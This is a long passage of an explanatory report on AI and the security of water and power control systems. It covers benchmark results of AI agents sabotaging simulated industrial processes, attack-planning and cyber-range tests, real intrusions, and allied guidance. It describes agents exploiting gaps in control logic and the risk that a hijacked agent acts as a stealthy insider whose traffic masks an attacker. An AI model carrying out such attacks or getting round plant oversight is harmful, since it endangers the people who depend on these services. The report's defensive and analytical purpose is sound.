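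The tests covered three American models (OpenAI's GPT 5.5, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash) and two Chinese ones (DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.7). Each model had three runs on each of the 16 combinations of controller and process. Of the 240 runs, 75 (31%) succeeded.

| Stage | Runs that reached it | Runs lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Found the controller's service | 191 | 49 |
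| Read valid data | 142 | 49 |
| Wrote a value the controller accepted | 141 | 1 |
| Changed a value that the process uses | 137 | 4 |
| Disturbed the process for 5 seconds | 115 | 22 |
| Held the harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 | 40 |

In 98 runs, the agents failed before reading any valid data, and 96 of those runs were on two of the four controllers. On one, every agent found the service but only 12 of 60 runs read valid data. On the other, only 12 of 60 runs found the service. Unfamiliar protocols therefore delayed the agents considerably, but owners shouldn't rely on that, because when the researchers repeated the test on a software controller with a single common protocol, all 60 runs got as far as changing the process.

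In 141 of the 142 runs where the AI model could read data, it went on to write some. This shows how easily an attacker with read access could also make changes where a plant's protocols have no authentication and nothing else restricts writing. The researchers had deliberately left the controllers writable, so the figure does not show how many real plants are this exposed.

The last two stages show that the control logic hindered the attacks. Of the 137 runs that changed a relevant value, 62 failed to hold the harmful state. The four linked tanks were hardest, with 11 successes in 33 such runs, because the agent had to overfill one tank while keeping another about half full. The single tank was easiest, with 25 successes in 34. Its controller forced the level down only at 90%, but the harmful range began at 85%, so an agent could keep the level between the two. An alarm set for the most extreme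 case leaves a similar gap in a real plant. Zhou and colleagues recommend that plants protect against whole dangerous ranges and combinations of values, and that independent safety equipment not rely on values an intruder can change through the same controller.

More detailed readings helped the agents cause lasting harm. When the researchers added readings such as the state of the control loop, in 90 runs on three of the processes, the share of agents that turned a relevant change into lasting harm rose from 44% to 64%. Hiding these readings isn't practical because operators need them, so it is better to keep access to them separate from permission to change settings. If an agent needs both to do its work, anyone who hijacked it would have much of what the successful runs used.

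Success rates varied widely between models around the 31% average. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs. It succeeded at least once on each of the 16 combinations, but in all three runs on only nine. The other four models succeeded in 37 of 192 runs, or 19%. The researchers counted refusals as failures, so a low score could partly reflect unwillingness. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so agents can probably do more now than these results show.

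In other respects, the test was easier than a real attack. The agents began with access that an intruder would first have to gain, and no operator was there to notice a rising tank level or switch to manual control. Failed experiments also did no damage in the simulation, but they may damage real equipment. The security company Forescout accidentally destroyed hardware while using Claude to help adapt an attack from one PLC model to another, according to OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor. The work still needed significant human guidance.

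### Attack plans on paper

In an October 2026 study, the American security company Frenos tested ten AI models, which it did not name, on planning attacks on infrastructure. The 16,980 tests comprised 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan and 576 runs in a simulator, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*.

The three best models produced a workable attack plan in 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also counted as frontier models managed only 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9%, according to Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the best foreign one reached 36.2% and the best American one 5.2%. Anthropic and OpenAI banned the attacker after Monterrey, but they could not have done so if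 the attacker had run a model on their own computers. Key4biz notes that the study did not establish when, or whether, open-weight models would catch up with the three leaders.

A plan in this test was far from an attack. Frenos told each model about the target, the access it already had, the actions available and the goal. No model had to find a real target or weakness. Each only had to put suitable steps in the right order, and a simulator then checked whether the plan would work. Some models left out necessary steps or assumed privileges they did not have.

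Even a correct plan can fail because every step has to work. In a hypothetical ten-step plan where each step works 95% of the time, all ten would succeed in about 60% of attempts. The PLCBench agents showed a similar loss on real controllers, where 137 runs changed the right kind of value and 75 achieved the goal. An agent that can see what went wrong and try again, as the Booz Allen models did, would do better than this arithmetic suggests.

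Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, said that the researchers had used a relatively simple setup and that better tools might improve the scores (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*). That is plausible, but the study did not measure it. Sabin also points out that a failed attempt can disrupt an industrial system, as routine office scans have done, so a low success rate doesn't make attempts harmless.

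Frenos sells this kind of analysis. Process Online's *Claroty and Frenos partner to reduce OT downtime risk* describes a service in which Frenos's AI agent simulates attacks on a model of a customer's plant. High scores help advertise the product, though Frenos also disclosed the weak results and the errors in the plans.

### The British government's test networks

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. On test networks, the models attempted a seven-step attack on an industrial control system and a 32-step attack on a corporate network. They got further when they could use more computing power per attempt. Each time AISI multiplied the computing power by the same factor, progress increased by roughly the same amount, and AISI saw no levelling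 off. An attacker can therefore get somewhat better results by using more computing power, without waiting for a better model.

AISI's newest and hardest network, Zero Energy, is an office network despite its name. It belongs to a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research, and has three parts, for offices, administrators and researchers. AISI spent five months building it and did not plant a way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

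On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had gained control of the research network in all 12 attempts, and that the slightly older GPT-6 Astra had done so in every run it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours. To get past the protections, the two successful models did original research into how the systems worked and built their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier networks.

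Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes test conditions that favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI builds into its public versions. The computers ran automated protection, but no person or AI was responding to the intrusion. One important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. However, AISI thinks the models could do better with a bigger budget or human guidance.

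The result matters to a utility because its office network is often the way into the plant. At Monterrey, up-to-date software and careful handling of passwords seem to have contained the intruder. Zero Energy was also a hardened network, but the model breached it without anyone steering. This doesn't show that Monterrey's defences would now fail, because the intruder there used older commercial models with safeguards on. But a utility has less reason than it had a year ago to assume that its office network will withstand an attack, so it has more reason to make the boundary with the plant strong enough to hold if the office network is breached.

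Peter Haigh of the NCSC, which helped review the network's security design, said the test did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. The agency nevertheless advised organisations to treat any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date and to take old systems offline. A utility can act on the advice about risk assessments in a few weeks, but taking old systems offline is much harder in a plant, where a 15-year-old controller may be the only thing running the pumps.

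### The same ability in defenders' hands

Defenders can use models to attack their own systems before attackers do. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes a project with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory that runs a realistic simulation of a water treatment plant for CISA. PNNL researchers gave Claude a set of prepared tools and had it reconstruct attacks on the simulated plant from plain-language instructions. PNNL estimates that a reconstruction took three hours instead of several weeks.

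When one of the prepared tools failed, Claude found another known technique that did the same job. This persistence also made the Booz Allen models hard to stop, but here it helped the defenders complete their exercise. The project used Claude Sonnet 4 in the summer of 2025, so a current model would probably do better. PNNL estimated the time saving itself, and Anthropic, which sells the model, published the estimate.

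The main benefit is probably that tests can be repeated quickly. A plant that has changed its firewall rules can rerun the same attack that afternoon to see whether the change worked, which few utilities could afford to do with human experts. But faster testing doesn't speed up repairs. An owner who learns of ten weaknesses in three hours may still have to wait months for a shutdown before fixing them, and an attacker can use them in the meantime.

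Utilities may not have to rely on vendors for this kind of evidence. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) announced Stormbreaker, which the department developed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to test language models and agents in power systems and plant environments. Utilities can use it to study both defensive and offensive uses of AI. Testers can change one thing at a time, such as the model's instructions or tools, or make a task harder until the model fails. Finding that point would supply the information missing from Booz Allen's eight out of eight.

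### Does AI supply the engineering knowledge?

The security company Kaspersky reviewed about forty attacks on industrial organisations from the second quarter of 2026 and described many attempts to tamper with industrial systems as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". Help Net Security concludes more broadly from the review that physical damage has stayed rare mainly because few attackers understand the machinery, even when they can reach it.

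Two cases from the review illustrate the argument. An intruder who knew something about refrigeration altered a system at an Israeli food producer so that liquid carbon dioxide flooded and destroyed the compressors. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. By contrast, ZionSiphon, malicious software aimed at Israeli water treatment plants, deleted itself because of a coding error. Its developers had finished the part that spreads the program but had never properly written the part meant to raise chlorine levels.

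The argument is persuasive for deliberate destruction, but a few cases cannot show that lack of knowledge was the main obstacle. Independent safety equipment prevents some damage regardless of the attacker's skill, and governments with skilled hackers may hold back for fear of retaliation. A list of attacks would not show either effect. ZionSiphon is also weaker evidence than it looks, because its first failure was a programming mistake rather than a misunderstanding of water treatment.

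An attacker also needs very little engineering knowledge to interrupt a service. Stopping the pumps at 12 stations takes no knowledge of how a pump breaks, and in the worked example seven districts lost their water without any damage to equipment. The accident in Forescout's laboratory suggests that ignorance can itself cause damage. So the need for engineering knowledge protects compressors and turbines better than it protects supply.

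PLCBench offers the best evidence on whether AI can supply the missing knowledge. The agents had no equations for the process and no map of the controller, and they often worked out by experiment which values mattered. Zhou and colleagues conclude that attackers no longer need complete knowledge of a specific target before they start, because a capable agent can recover some of it during the attack. This conflicts with *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, an older paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, which predicted that using machine learning to model industrial processes would make skilled attackers better without helping unskilled ones.

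But the researchers told the agents which state was harmful, so the agents had to find a way to overfill a tank without having to know that overfilling it would matter. Frenos also gave its models the goal. The intruder at the food producer had to know that liquid would wreck a compressor before the technical work was worth doing. Neither test measured whether a model can supply that kind of knowledge.

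Booz Allen's models came somewhat closer. Without any engineering documents, one recognised a protective relay from its network traffic, marked it as critical to safety and worked out how someone might interfere with it. Another mapped the robotic arm's limits before moving it. Recognising important equipment is part of an engineer's knowledge, and Claude had already done this with the gateway at Monterrey. None of these tests required the further knowledge of how to ruin a particular machine despite its safety equipment and before anyone intervenes.

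Experimenting is also riskier for an attacker in a working plant than in PLCBench, where agents could make up to 100 attempts with nobody watching. In a plant, each wrong guess might trip a safety system or show up on an operator's screen. Attackers lose much of their freedom to experiment if staff notice and investigate unexplained changes, but they keep most of it if the plant runs unattended overnight and an agent reads the alarms on the staff's behalf.

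## Attacks on water and power, and the national security case

Between December 2025 and July 2026, intruders disrupted water utilities, a power station and a heating plant in the United States, Britain and Poland, stopping pumps and turbines. According to Help Net Security, nobody has publicly attributed the American or British incidents to AI. Polish investigators attribute the attack in their country to a human group, though they suspect that an AI model wrote one of the group's tools. Most of the intruders seem to have got in through poorly protected equipment.

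| Place and date | Weak point | What stopped working | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, 26–27 July 2026 | Controllers open to the internet or mobile networks | Automatic control at more than 30 water systems | No reported loss of supply |
| United States as a whole, from late July 2026 | Controllers open to the internet | Equipment at utilities in at least seven states | Some loss of pressure and flooding |
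| Britain, July 2026 | Reportedly a poorly secured controller | A small gas-turbine plant, for four days | None on the wider system |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 29 December 2025 | Weak remote logins and default passwords | Remote monitoring and control at 30 or more sites | None |
| Smaller Polish heating plant, 29 December 2025 | A default password on a shared private network | A steam turbine and water treatment | None |

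### Minnesota and the American water campaign

On Monday 27 July 2026, public works staff in Braham, Minnesota, found a fault in the well that supplies the town's water tower. They noticed it before any automatic alert reached them. They isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes, according to CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems*. The tower usually holds about two days' water, and residents lost no service.

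Intruders hit 36 community water systems in the state that Sunday and Monday, according to IBTimes UK's *Iran-Linked Hackers Hit 36 Minnesota Water Systems*. In Plymouth, they compromised equipment at two water towers and several sewage pumping stations, so the city disconnected the equipment and ran operations by hand. Maple Plain declared a local emergency. State officials found no evidence that the attacks contaminated water or interrupted its delivery.

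Although the attack in Minnesota reached more places, the state fared better than the fictional utility with 12 pumping stations. Each town had its own staff and stored water, so dozens of repairs could go on at once instead of waiting for a single crew.

The weak point was a common one, and CISA urged utilities to take controllers off the public internet. It also warned about default passwords and remote connections that owners may not have fully documented. Kurt Gaudette, head of intelligence at Dragos, called such targets "very low-hanging fruit", according to Straight Arrow News' *Officials suspect Iran is behind cyberattacks on Minnesota's water*. CISA had warned in April that hackers affiliated with Iran were targeting the same devices. After the attack, Braham made sure its system had no connection to the public internet.

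The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) lists worse effects reported by some other utilities, including loss of pressure and flooding. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. At one organisation, staff noticed that the control programs at several sites did not match and found that someone had altered them. The FBI also saw that outside suppliers had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, so an intruder who gets into one network may already know how to get into another.

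The FBI counted at least seven affected states on 30 July. ABC News soon reported at least 12, according to The Record. Axios' *Cyberattacks target water systems in at least 12 states* (2026) describes the campaign as one of the broadest known against American municipal water systems.

American intelligence agencies think Iran was probably responsible. The United States had been at war with Iran since February, the intruders demanded no ransom, and the security company Tenable saw similarities to a group tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. But officials called the assessment preliminary, and investigators also considered whether someone had posed as Iranian to inflame the conflict. President Trump rejected the Iranian explanation and blamed the state's "grossly incompetent" government, though a foreign attacker and a careless owner can both be to blame for the same failure.

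### The British gas plant

The public learned of the British attack about a month later, when the Telegraph attributed it to hackers linked to Iran. A government spokesperson said the attack affected "a small-scale energy generator" and never put the wider energy system at risk, according to The Irish Times (2026). Officials have not said who did it or how. Two days after the Telegraph's report, they briefed energy company chiefs on protecting their sites, according to Reuters' *UK briefs energy chiefs after Iran-linked cyber attack reports*.

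An outside specialist quoted by Security Magazine said that reports pointed to a controller without basic protections, possibly in a supporting system. The failure of a supporting system, such as the controller that manages a plant's water supply, can shut down the plant even if nobody has tampered with the turbine.

The same specialist saw "a real gap in knowledge" about what happened. Nobody has publicly explained why this plant took four days to restart when Braham took 90 minutes. An explanation might be more useful to other operators than the attacker's name.

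### Sabotage in Poland

The Polish attacks are much better documented. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, describes coordinated attacks on 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms. The attackers targeted at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska compares the attacks to arson because their only aim was destruction.

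At the farms, the intruders damaged the devices that connect each site to the regional grid company. The farms kept generating, but the grid companies lost contact with them. The remote-access gateways were open to the internet and did not require a second proof of identity, and many devices behind them still had default passwords. CERT Polska says companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts at several sites. At some farms, the operator's computer had a different password, and the intruders failed to break into it and left it undamaged.

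An intruder explored the large plant's control systems from the spring of 2025 and copied its account database in July. Late that year, an intruder tried to destroy data, but software that monitors the plant's computers detected and blocked the attempt. CERT Polska could not confirm that the same group was behind both intrusions.

A second heating plant, which serves about 50,000 people, fared worse. At about seven in the morning, its controllers stopped, along with its steam turbine and the equipment that treats its process water. Operators reloaded the controllers from backups. The outage was short, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. CERT Polska needed more than three months to work out what had happened, and published its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* in August 2026.

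The intruder had reached this plant from one of the wind farms. Both sites had a device on a private mobile network that a grid company used to communicate with remote equipment. Any device on the network could contact any other, and the heating plant's device still had its default password. CERT Polska found this arrangement common in Poland and believes it is widespread abroad. It now advises operators who cannot check a private network's protections themselves to trust that network no more than the internet.

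The owner nearly missed the attack. Contractors were doing maintenance at the plant, so the owner assumed they had caused the stoppage by mistake and reported it only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks. The intruder was still in the network when the repair began, and the repair erased the controllers' logs before CERT Polska investigated. At a plant that uses an AI agent, the owner could also mistake an attack for something the agent did.

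CERT Polska linked the attack to Static Tundra, a group associated with Russia's FSB security service, because the attackers' network infrastructure overlapped with the group's. The security companies ESET and Dragos attributed it to a different group with moderate confidence (The Hacker News, 2026). CERT Polska compared one of the file-destroying programs with tools used by Sandworm, another group tied to Russia, but judged the resemblance too weak to establish who was responsible.

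CERT Polska thinks a language model wrote much of the program used to attack the manufacturing company, partly because the comments in the code made no sense. The program seems to have used a shortcut meant to destroy files faster, but the shortcut was slower in practice. People still chose the targets and ran the attack.

### The American warning of August 2026

On 19 August 2026, five American agencies warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that hackers were using AI to write attack scripts for industrial controllers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence and defends sensitive government networks, issued the warning with CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency.

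The agencies had seen unnamed hackers searching for controllers that were open to the internet and ran old software or lacked protection. The hackers used AI to turn public information about these devices into scripts, which they disguised as ordinary monitoring tools. The scripts could read and change a controller's data. The targeted devices include controllers designed for safety functions.

The agencies think the hackers were testing their tools and studying their targets to cause disruption later. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. The agencies also write that AI is "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time such work takes. They give no measurements, but Booz Allen's factory test also suggests this.

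The agencies ask operators to first list every controller of this kind that they own, then test and install security fixes, take controllers off the internet, and let only approved engineering computers connect to them. Anyone who logs in remotely should have to give a second proof of identity. Operators should also check controllers against clean backups and watch for unexpected changes. Owners who rely on contractors should pass the warning on to them, since a contractor may have left open a connection that the owner doesn't know about.

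Some of the monitoring advice would be awkward for a utility with its own AI agent. The agencies suggest looking for activity at night, changes that match no work order, and traffic that looks like a script rather than a person. An agent that reschedules pumps overnight could produce all of these. If its commands carry no separate identity and no record of the task they were part of, staff will either chase false alarms or learn to ignore them, and a hacker's script could then pass for the agent.

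Benny Czarny, chief executive of the security company OPSWAT, thought the warning mattered more as a reminder of basic protection than for what it revealed about AI. Operators should "stop giving attackers a path to the critical system", Infosecurity Magazine quoted him as saying. His company sells such protection, but the agencies' own list of measures supports him, because nearly all of them would work equally well against a human-written script.

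### The argument for treating this as national security

The national security case starts from the fact that a state that wants to cut off an enemy's electricity during a war has to get into the network beforehand and learn which equipment matters. The standard example is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the American government says works for China. In February 2024, CISA, the NSA and the FBI reported that the group had entered the office networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and in some cases had kept its access for at least five years. The agencies said that its choice of targets did not fit ordinary spying, and concluded that it was preparing to disrupt plant equipment in a crisis or war. China denies involvement.

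That conclusion is an inference, since the group has not carried out the disruption. The Polish case is better evidence that preparation can end in sabotage, because the intruder explored the smaller heating plant for about a week before stopping its turbine. Other governments may be preparing too. FBI Deputy Director Christopher Raia told Congress in November 2026 that Iran, Russia and North Korea seek access to American infrastructure for possible use in a future conflict, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems*. Dragos reports that several hacking groups have moved from looking around plants to mapping their control loops. It takes this as a sign that someone has told them "to prepare to act, not just to maintain options", as quoted in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*.

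Such access concerns a whole government because a population relies on a few services. One Polish plant heats the homes of hundreds of thousands of people. The services also rely on one another, since water pumps need electricity and many power stations need water. The Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack*, the electricity entry in Britain's national risk register, describes a scenario in which an attack shuts down the entire national transmission network. Everyone without a generator would lose power at once, the failure would spread to telecommunications, water, sewage, fuel and gas, and people would die.

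Planners treat this scenario as a plausible worst case, not a prediction. No recent incident has come close to it. Polish analysts calculated that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 attacked farms had stopped generating. A failure spreads widely only if the first loss is large enough, so a transmission network or a big city's waterworks warrants much more national concern than a single solar farm.

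The United States also has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems to defend, according to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, and many belong to towns like Braham, which has about 1,700 people. A town's public works crew cannot be expected to keep out a foreign intelligence service. Dragos found, for example, that Volt Typhoon spent more than 300 days in the network of a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts.

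After the July attacks, the water utilities' association AWWA (2026) asked Congress for support that it says utilities have long needed. Jones (2026) reports in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* that calls for minimum standards and shared intelligence also grew.

The help small towns need may be fairly cheap. Gus Serino, a control-systems consultant and former water engineer, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the effort and expense of fixing these systems "is not that much". He thinks the fixes would remove most of the easy targets, though not all the risk. A federal rule would have made utilities do more, but the EPA withdrew it after several states sued. A small town can't match a foreign state's hackers, but in July they seem mostly to have looked for towns that had left a controller open.

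An intruder preparing for a future conflict needs access that keeps working and attracts no attention. Volt Typhoon relied on stolen accounts and on tools already installed on its victims' computers. An AI agent with wide standing access combines an account with an installed tool. Its account is always open, and staff expect it to connect to many systems. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that an attacker could turn a compromised agent into an insider threat that steals data or disables defences while appearing to work normally.

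No one has publicly reported a state using a utility's agent in this way, so this part of the argument is a forecast. The forecast is reasonable because it doesn't require attackers to have new skills. Intruders already used stolen accounts to move freely through the large Polish plant's office network.

### What intelligence agencies say themselves

In the opening paragraph of their May 2026 guidance on AI agents, the agencies write that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and that defenders need controls "to protect national security and critical infrastructure" from the resulting risks. They tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent that controls pumps and holds a key to 12 stations would break both rules.

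Six agencies from five countries wrote the guidance. The Australian Signals Directorate and the NSA are signals-intelligence agencies, which intercept foreign communications. The cyber security centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand each belong to such an agency. CISA is the only one of the six outside signals intelligence. When the NSA announced the August warning about controllers, it especially urged operators of national security systems in the military and the defence industry to act, because they use some of the same equipment as waterworks (NSA, 2026).

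The authorship is weaker evidence of a grave threat than it may look. These governments keep much of their civilian cyber defence inside their intelligence services, so the same offices publish routine advice about passwords. Their staff do see reports of foreign hacking that outsiders don't, which gives their judgement some weight but also means outsiders can't check it.

### Reasons for doubt

Physical attacks are still rare. Waterfall Security Solutions, an Israeli security company, counted 57 worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress that Iranian attacks had "historically been localized and caused minimal damage", as quoted in Report's *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), but warned that weak protection could still have devastating consequences. In *Iran Cyberattacks Against Minnesota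 Water Systems* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier also saw no real damage so far. Ordinary faults can disrupt more people. When outages hit American banks and air travel in November 2026, officials traced them to maintenance and technical changes and found no sign of an attack.

The count of 57 is probably too low, though. One Polish plant nearly recorded sabotage as a contractor's error, and the British public heard nothing for a month. The rate may also be rising. The Minnesota attack reached more than half as many sites as Waterfall counted worldwide in a year, although Waterfall might count it as one attack or leave out systems that kept supplying water. In Europe, suspected Iranian hackers remotely heated hundreds of shop refrigerators to as much as 49 degrees Celsius, spoiling food, according to NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems*.

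Paddy Harrington, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told TechTarget that criminal groups want money and gain little from hurting people, while states fear retaliation. That fear probably restrains a government less once it is at war, as Iran was in July. Katell Thielemann of the research firm Gartner worries more about activists and lone attackers, who can now use AI to learn about a plant from public manuals.

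There is little evidence of AI attacking infrastructure by itself. People directed the intrusion at Monterrey, and the August warning describes people using AI to write scripts. This is a good reason to distrust predictions of autonomous attacks on the grid. The lack of evidence matters less to a utility deciding how much access to give its own agent, because an intruder with a stolen key does not need AI.

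Security companies such as Waterfall, Dragos and OPSWAT also benefit from a security framing, though Waterfall's low count does little to help its sales. The August warning names three commercial monitoring products as examples and states that the government endorses none of them. A small town that treats these examples as recommendations might buy monitoring software before disconnecting an exposed controller, when it should disconnect the controller first.

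Secrecy is the more serious drawback. SecurityWeek noted that British officials had released almost nothing about the gas plant and seemed to want to keep the attack as quiet as possible. Some silence is sensible while investigators are working or a weakness remains unfixed. But after a suspected Russian attack on heating in midwinter, CERT Polska published how the intruders got in and listed changes for other operators to make. Operators with similar private mobile networks can now check them, while British operators using the same controller as the gas plant have no official account of what to fix.

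## The allied principles for AI in operational technology

CISA and ASD's ACSC published the *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025, less than four weeks before the sabotage in Poland. They wrote the principles with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. The principles cover AI in plant equipment, while the May 2026 guidance covers AI agents in any organisation.

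There are four principles:

1. Understand AI. Owners should learn how it can fail in a plant and train staff to recognise the failures.
2. Consider whether the plant needs it. Owners should check whether an established tool would do the job before they try a newer one.
3. Set up governance. Someone has to be responsible for the AI system, and staff should test it away from live equipment first.
4. Build in oversight and failsafes, so that people can see what the AI does and the plant keeps running when it fails.

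The advice covers machine learning, language models and AI agents. Owners may also apply it to the statistical formulas and rule-based automation that plants have used for many years, though the agencies think these raise simpler questions. In the document, "safety" always means physical safety, such as keeping a pipe from bursting.

The agencies state that following the document is voluntary. But a specialist quoted by ClearanceJobs, a careers and news site for Americans with security clearances, expects buyers to write such advice into contracts, and insurers and boards to judge operators by it.

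BP, some Australian infrastructure operators and five technology companies contributed to the text. Some of those companies, such as Darktrace and Nozomi Networks, sell the kind of anomaly detection the agencies recommend. The recommendation is still sensible, but a small utility shouldn't treat it as a list of products to buy.

### Which AI at which level

The agencies sort AI uses by Purdue level.

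| Purdue level | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|
| 0, field devices | None directly; sensors supply data for training models |
| 1, local controllers | Small predictive models that spot abnormal readings or balance loads |
| 2, supervision of one process | Predictive models that look for early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3, supervision of a site | Predictive models that forecast maintenance or advise operators |
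| 4 and 5, business networks | Language models and agents that improve office work or analyse data exported from the plant |

Several risks the agencies list explain why language models sit at the top. A language model can invent a plausible reading or limit. Its answers vary, its reasons are hard to audit, and it may respond too slowly for a control loop. A predictive model can be wrong too, but it usually returns a number, and an engineer can set the controller to ignore numbers outside a given range. An error in an office report also cannot affect a pump until somebody acts on it.

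The table describes what is typical and does not include any prohibitions. Vendors are already working closer to the equipment. In October 2026, Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced agents that would run near plant operations and "recommend or initiate corrective actions", according to Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents*. The companies say staff will keep control of critical decisions. Whether this fits the agencies' advice depends largely on which actions the agents are allowed to initiate.

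### Safety decisions

The firmest rule is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in a plant, because they can invent information. If an operator asks a language model whether a pipe can take more pressure, the model might cite the limit for a different pipe, and the operator could not easily tell from the answer that it was wrong.

The rule may not cover stopping the pumps at 12 stations, because an engineer might not class that as a safety decision. The other rules therefore have to protect supply.

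### Sending data out so that nothing needs to come in

The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system. If the AI system instead logs in to the plant to fetch readings, it needs an account and an open connection into the plant, and anyone who takes over the system gets both. The agencies call this a "persistent attack path into OT".

| Design | Who opens the connection | What an intruder in the AI system can send to the plant |
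|---|---|---|
| AI system logs in to the plant | The AI system | Anything its credential permits |
| Plant connects outward to the AI system | The plant | Replies, while the connection is open |
| Plant sends through a data diode | The plant | Nothing by that route |

NCSC advises starting every connection from inside the plant, so that the plant's firewall needs no opening for inbound connections, which attackers search for. But most connections carry replies, and a flaw in the software that reads them could still let an intruder in. A one-way data diode removes that possibility. Plants that send monitoring data to a cloud service often use one, according to techUK (2024), a British technology trade body.

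A one-way design that uses a diode limits the AI to advising operators. At the utility with 12 pumping stations, the plant could send tank levels to an agent in the office, which would draft a schedule for the night. An operator would then enter the schedule in SCADA. Entering one schedule a night by hand is easy, but entering adjustments every five minutes would be impractical. A diode also prevents the receiver from confirming that a reading arrived, so the software has to number its messages to make gaps detectable.

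The design does not protect data that has already left the plant. The agencies warn that network diagrams and engineering drawings stay useful to attackers for years, and that an AI model trained on a plant's readings may retain traces of them. Bad advice can also get back into the plant when an operator types it in.

### Limits on active control

The agencies say AI should have only limited active control of a plant without a human in the loop, meaning a person who takes part in the decision. Their reasons are safety and delay. An AI system may be too slow for processes that need strict timing. For example, one language model took 34 seconds to adjust a heater.

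For an AI system that only advises, the principles suggest putting its recommendations through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. For one that rewrites control logic, they suggest points at which it has to stop for a person, such as when a value crosses a threshold, a second sensor disagrees with the first, or equipment changes state (for instance, from running to stopped). The last of these would have required the agent with the 12-station key to ask before it stopped the first pump.

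The agencies call for limiting unsupervised control rather than forbidding it, and they do not say how much is acceptable. An agent allowed to move a tank's target level between 60% and 90% overnight arguably satisfies the rule, because the worst outcome is mild.

### Something to fall back on

Any process that uses AI should be able to return to ordinary automation or manual work if the AI system crashes, loses its connection or slowly becomes less accurate. This slow decline, called model drift, happens when the plant changes after the model is trained, for example when the utility replaces a pump.

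If the agent sends no valid schedule by a set time, the controllers go back to their level rule. A schedule that is valid in form but wrong does not trigger this switch. The agencies advise owners to set performance and safety thresholds below which the plant stops using the AI. In a waterworks, the best threshold is probably a minimum tank level, because nobody has to work out whether the agent is at fault before switching.

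Owners also need something to fall back on if the AI fails. If an owner removes the old control program to save on maintenance, the only fallback is manual work, which is a poor option when one crew covers 12 stations. NCSC also wants owners to check that the manual procedure is clear and tested. The agencies tell owners to include AI failures in their emergency plans, including how to bypass the system.

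Equipment that an owner bought for other reasons sometimes contains AI. The agencies therefore advise owners to ask vendors where the AI is, whether the device works without a constant link to the vendor's cloud, and under what conditions the operator can switch the AI features off, since there is no fallback if nobody on site can disable them.

### A name of its own in the logs

Logs should record the AI under an identity distinct from that of any ordinary user or machine. If an agent uses the shift operator's account, nobody can tell from the log which of them stopped a pump.

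The agencies also want the log to include the AI's inputs and outputs. These records help staff investigate an unexplained stoppage but do not prevent one.

### The generator that an AI may watch

The agencies' fictional case of predicting generator failures also shows how a company might assess such a project. The company first defines success as 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in how effectively it uses its equipment. It then requires the system to protect its data in transit and in storage, log every access, and use no more than 80% of the network's capacity. False alarms must be rare, and each alarm must give staff enough context to act on it.

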